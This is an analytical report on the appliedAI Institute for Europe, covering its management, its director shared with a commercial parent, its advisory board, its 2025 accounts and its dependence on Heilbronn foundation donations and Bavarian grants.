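Andreas Liebl founded the institute and ran it alone for about a year. Frauke Goll joined him as second managing director in July 2023, according to *Neue Doppelspitze* (2023), the institute's notice of her appointment. She came from the FZI, a computer science research centre in Karlsruhe, where she had led the department for innovation, strategy and transfer for more than five years. "Transfer" here means getting research into use, which Liebl had complained in 2018 was lacking.

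At the FZI, Goll had started several projects of this kind, including an applied AI hub in Karlsruhe and a European Digital Innovation Hub for AI and cybersecurity. Such hubs usually depend on public grants, so she knew a source of money that the institute had hardly used. In 2025, while she was in office, the institute received a large grant from Bavaria. She may have helped win it, but Liebl's commercial company already had years of experience with Bavarian grants.

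Goll was managing director for two years and nine months, until 1 April 2026. REVISA Andresen gives the end date but no reason for the departure. Liebl alone signed the institute's accounts on 30 April, and on 1 July he was the only legal representative named in Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags appliedAI Institute for Europe gGmbH* (2026). By then, the institute had apparently not appointed a successor to Goll.

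Liebl is also still managing director of the commercial company, according to Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags appliedAI Initiative GmbH* (2026), dated 23 July. In 2025 he shared that post with Moritz Gräter, who is also chief executive of IPAI, according to IPAI (2026), so one person from each side of the joint venture was managing the institute's owner.

Gräter signed the commercial company's accounts on 6 May 2026, but the July entry does not include him. It lists Rade Milinkovic, the finance director, as the only other person who can represent the company. Gräter may have left in between, or the company may have omitted him.

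### One director for two companies

Sharing a director has practical advantages. Liebl hears from the commercial company's customers where they get stuck, and the institute can build its courses and tools around those problems. The arrangement may also save the institute part of a salary, but outsiders can't check this because both companies use a legal exemption to keep their directors' pay private.

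The main risk is in contracts between the two companies, such as the service contract, because Liebl can sign them for both sides. Section 181 of the German Civil Code normally forbids a representative from doing this or from making a contract with himself. The institute's exemption, as REVISA Andresen describes it, doesn't allow Liebl to sell his own services to the institute.

Corporate groups in Germany often grant this exemption, since they would otherwise need a second signatory for every internal contract. The exemption matters more for a charity, whose donors expect someone to bargain on its behalf. Until April 2026, Goll could at least have objected to a contract that favoured the parent, but the institute has had no second director since then.

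The parent is also responsible for supervising Liebl at the institute. On 26 June 2025 the shareholders' meetings of both companies approved the 2024 accounts and formally discharged the directors, meaning that they endorsed how the directors had run the business. The institute's only shareholder is the parent, which Liebl also manages. German law bars directors from voting on their own discharge, even on someone else's behalf, so Gräter or another of Liebl's colleagues at the parent presumably cast the vote.

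The institute's procedure for reporting misconduct has a similar weakness. In a legal notice online by August 2025, the institute lists Milinkovic, at the commercial company's address, as its chief financial officer and compliance officer. An employee's complaint that the parent was overcharging the institute would therefore go to the parent's own finance director. The institute does promise confidentiality and accepts anonymous reports online.

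### The advisory board

The institute's advisory board had five members at first. In an earlier legal notice, from July 2023 or later, the appliedAI Institute for Europe lists Helmut Schönenberger, Reinhold Geilsdörfer, Philipp Gerbert, Rolf Schumann and Volkmar Denner. By August 2025 it had added Kirsten Rulf and Gerhard Oswald. The notices give no employers, but most of the members are well known in German business:

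- **Munich:** Schönenberger is a co-founder and the chief executive of UnternehmerTUM. Gerbert, a former management consultant, has led TUM Venture Labs, which UnternehmerTUM half owns.
- **Heilbronn:** Geilsdörfer was managing director of the Dieter Schwarz Foundation when TUM School of Management (2023) quoted him in November 2023, and Fraunhofer (2024) still gave him that post a year later. Schumann has led the digital business of the Schwarz Group.
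- **Elsewhere:** Denner ran the engineering company Bosch until the end of 2021. Rulf is a partner at Boston Consulting Group and used to work on digital policy in the federal chancellery. Oswald is a former executive board member of SAP, one of the initiative's first partners.

Each side of the joint venture held two of the first five seats, and an outsider held the fifth. Since the additions, outsiders have held three of the seven seats, but people connected with the owners or the main donor still have a majority.

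The board probably advises more than it controls. German law doesn't require a company of this size to have one, and a voluntary board has only the powers that the articles or the shareholders give it. REVISA Andresen's legal annex covers the institute's purpose, shareholder, main contract and directors but doesn't mention the board. Its members could still make a bad decision awkward for Liebl, particularly the three who don't work for an owner or donor.

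### The money in 2025

The institute keeps a separate account of donations and programme funds that it has received but not yet spent. REVISA Andresen gives the movements for 2025:

| Donations and programme funds, 2025 | Euros |
|---|---|
| Unspent on 1 January | 479,702 |
| New donations | + 5,500,000 |
| New programme funds | + 1,100,000 |
| Spent during the year | − 5,545,320 |
| Unspent on 31 December | 1,534,382 |

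The money spent from this account made up about 95 percent of the institute's income for the year. The institute's own sales came to 191,000 euros, nearly twice as much as in 2024. More than half of these sales came from paid activities that German tax law treats as part of the charitable work. Most of the rest came from the new taxable business, which made a small profit, enough to cover the institute's costs for about a day.

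The institute spends most of its money on staff. Its 35 employees cost 3.66 million euros, or about 105,000 euros each, including the employer's social contributions. The commercial company's cost per employee was almost the same, based on REVISA Andresen's audit of that company. The comparison is rough, because the two may have different shares of part-time staff, but the institute doesn't seem to rely on low pay. The institute also spent 514,000 euros on advertising and travel, nearly three times what it earned from sales.

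The institute is too small for the law to require an audit, but its articles of association provide for one. On 30 April 2026, REVISA Andresen gave the 2025 accounts an unqualified opinion, meaning that the auditors had no objections. They looked especially closely at unspent donations and donation receipts. At year-end, the institute recorded a debt of 61,709.62 euros to its parent, and the parent recorded a claim for the same amount.

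The audit opinion is good evidence that the accounts are sound, but weaker evidence that the institute spent the money well. The auditors worked from samples, gave no opinion on how effective the internal controls were, and did not have to judge whether the management was economical. A table in their report on the sources and uses of funds gives a cash increase of 1.27 million euros, although the bank balance rose by only 1.03 million. The auditors seem to have added a correction of 123,000 euros that they should have subtracted. The table is in their commentary, outside the accounts covered by the opinion.

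### The foundation in Heilbronn

KI Stiftung Heilbronn gGmbH pays for most of the institute's work. Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags appliedAI Institute for Europe gGmbH* (2025) lists a donation of 5.49 to 5.50 million euros from the foundation for 2024. The institute's total donations for that year fall in the same range, so practically all of them came from the foundation. The institute declared no public grants above 10,000 euros that year.

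For 2025, the institute's entry in the Lobbyregister lists IPAI Foundation gGmbH as the main donor, with 6.59 to 6.60 million euros, and a separate grant of 1.09 to 1.10 million from Bavaria's digital ministry. Together these come to about 7.7 million euros, but the audited accounts show only 6.6 million in new money, of which 5.5 million were donations.

The institute most likely counted the Bavarian grant twice in its register entry. The auditors' table with the faulty cash figure also lists 6,596,902 euros in donations, which must include the programme funds. Copying that number into the register would give exactly the range shown there. The IPAI Foundation therefore probably gave 5.5 million euros in 2025, about 83 percent of the new money.

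KI Stiftung Heilbronn gave the same amount the year before. The two are most likely one organisation that changed its name, since both are charitable companies connected with AI in Heilbronn and the second replaced the first as main donor, giving the same annual sum. But the appliedAI Institute for Europe still named KI-Stiftung Heilbronn as its supporter on an events page with dates in June 2026. The institute may not have updated the text, or the two could be separate foundations funded by the same source.

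That source is probably mostly the Dieter Schwarz Foundation. VDE dialog's *A bird’s eye view of the IPAI* (2025) reports that it started IPAI with the state of Baden-Württemberg, the city of Heilbronn and the companies of the Schwarz Group, and that it provides most of IPAI's funding. The IPAI Foundation is closely connected with IPAI. IPAI's team page, *Shaping the future of AI together*, lists two employees who manage partnerships for the IPAI Foundation. Their jobs suggest that the IPAI Foundation has other partners or is looking for them, so some of its money may come from elsewhere.

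The institute works closely with its donor. It runs a studio in the visitor centre of IPAI Spaces in Heilbronn, where it offers free introductions to AI, and it planned to contribute interactive sessions to the foundation's AI festival in July 2026, according to the institute's *KI FESTIVAL 2026*. The studio may be one reason the institute spends so little on premises.

If the foundation stopped paying, the institute would soon run short of money. About 149,000 of the 1.53 million euros in its donation account have already gone into software and equipment. The rest would cover less than three months of spending at the 2025 rate, and some of it may be reserved for the Bavarian project. A sudden stop seems unlikely, since the foundation gave the same amount two years running and the Dieter Schwarz Foundation is investing long-term in Heilbronn. With its support, the research organisation Fraunhofer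 planned eight research and innovation centres there from 2025.

It is harder to say whether the donor influences the institute's views. The TUM School of Management reported that Geilsdörfer announced a partnership in November 2023 between the Dieter Schwarz Foundation's side and Aleph Alpha, a German developer of language models. In 2025 the institute argued that the EU's draft code of practice would be hard on new European model makers. That position would suit a funder with an interest in such a company. But many in German industry held the same view, and most of the institute's comment was about companies that build on other people's models.

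The institute's stance on the AI literacy requirement is evidence that its policy papers don't simply serve the commercial company. It is weaker evidence of independence from the foundation, which doesn't depend on selling AI courses. A donor that provides most of the budget can also influence an organisation's choice of topics without giving instructions, because the managers know that the donor decides whether to renew the funding.

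### Public money for both companies

Bavaria's digital ministry funds the institute through the AI innovation accelerator and its parent through KI Transfer Plus, the project for medium-sized companies. In the Lobbyregister, the parent describes the ministry's money as a partial reimbursement of costs. The register's figure of 3.6 million euros for the parent is doubtful. Based on the audited accounts, the two companies together received at most about 2 million euros from the ministry in 2025.

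There is a reasonable case for funding both. The institute can publish material that any company can use, while its parent works through the details with particular firms. But the two projects have similar aims, and the companies share a director and some of their administration, so the ministry needs to make sure it doesn't pay for the same work twice. Neither audit report mentions such a problem.

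The grant gives the institute a second source of income. Public money rose from almost nothing in 2024 to about a sixth of the institute's new funds in 2025. The institute therefore depends somewhat less on the foundation, but the share overstates the change, because the institute has to spend the grant on the Bavarian project and still needs donations for most of its other work.
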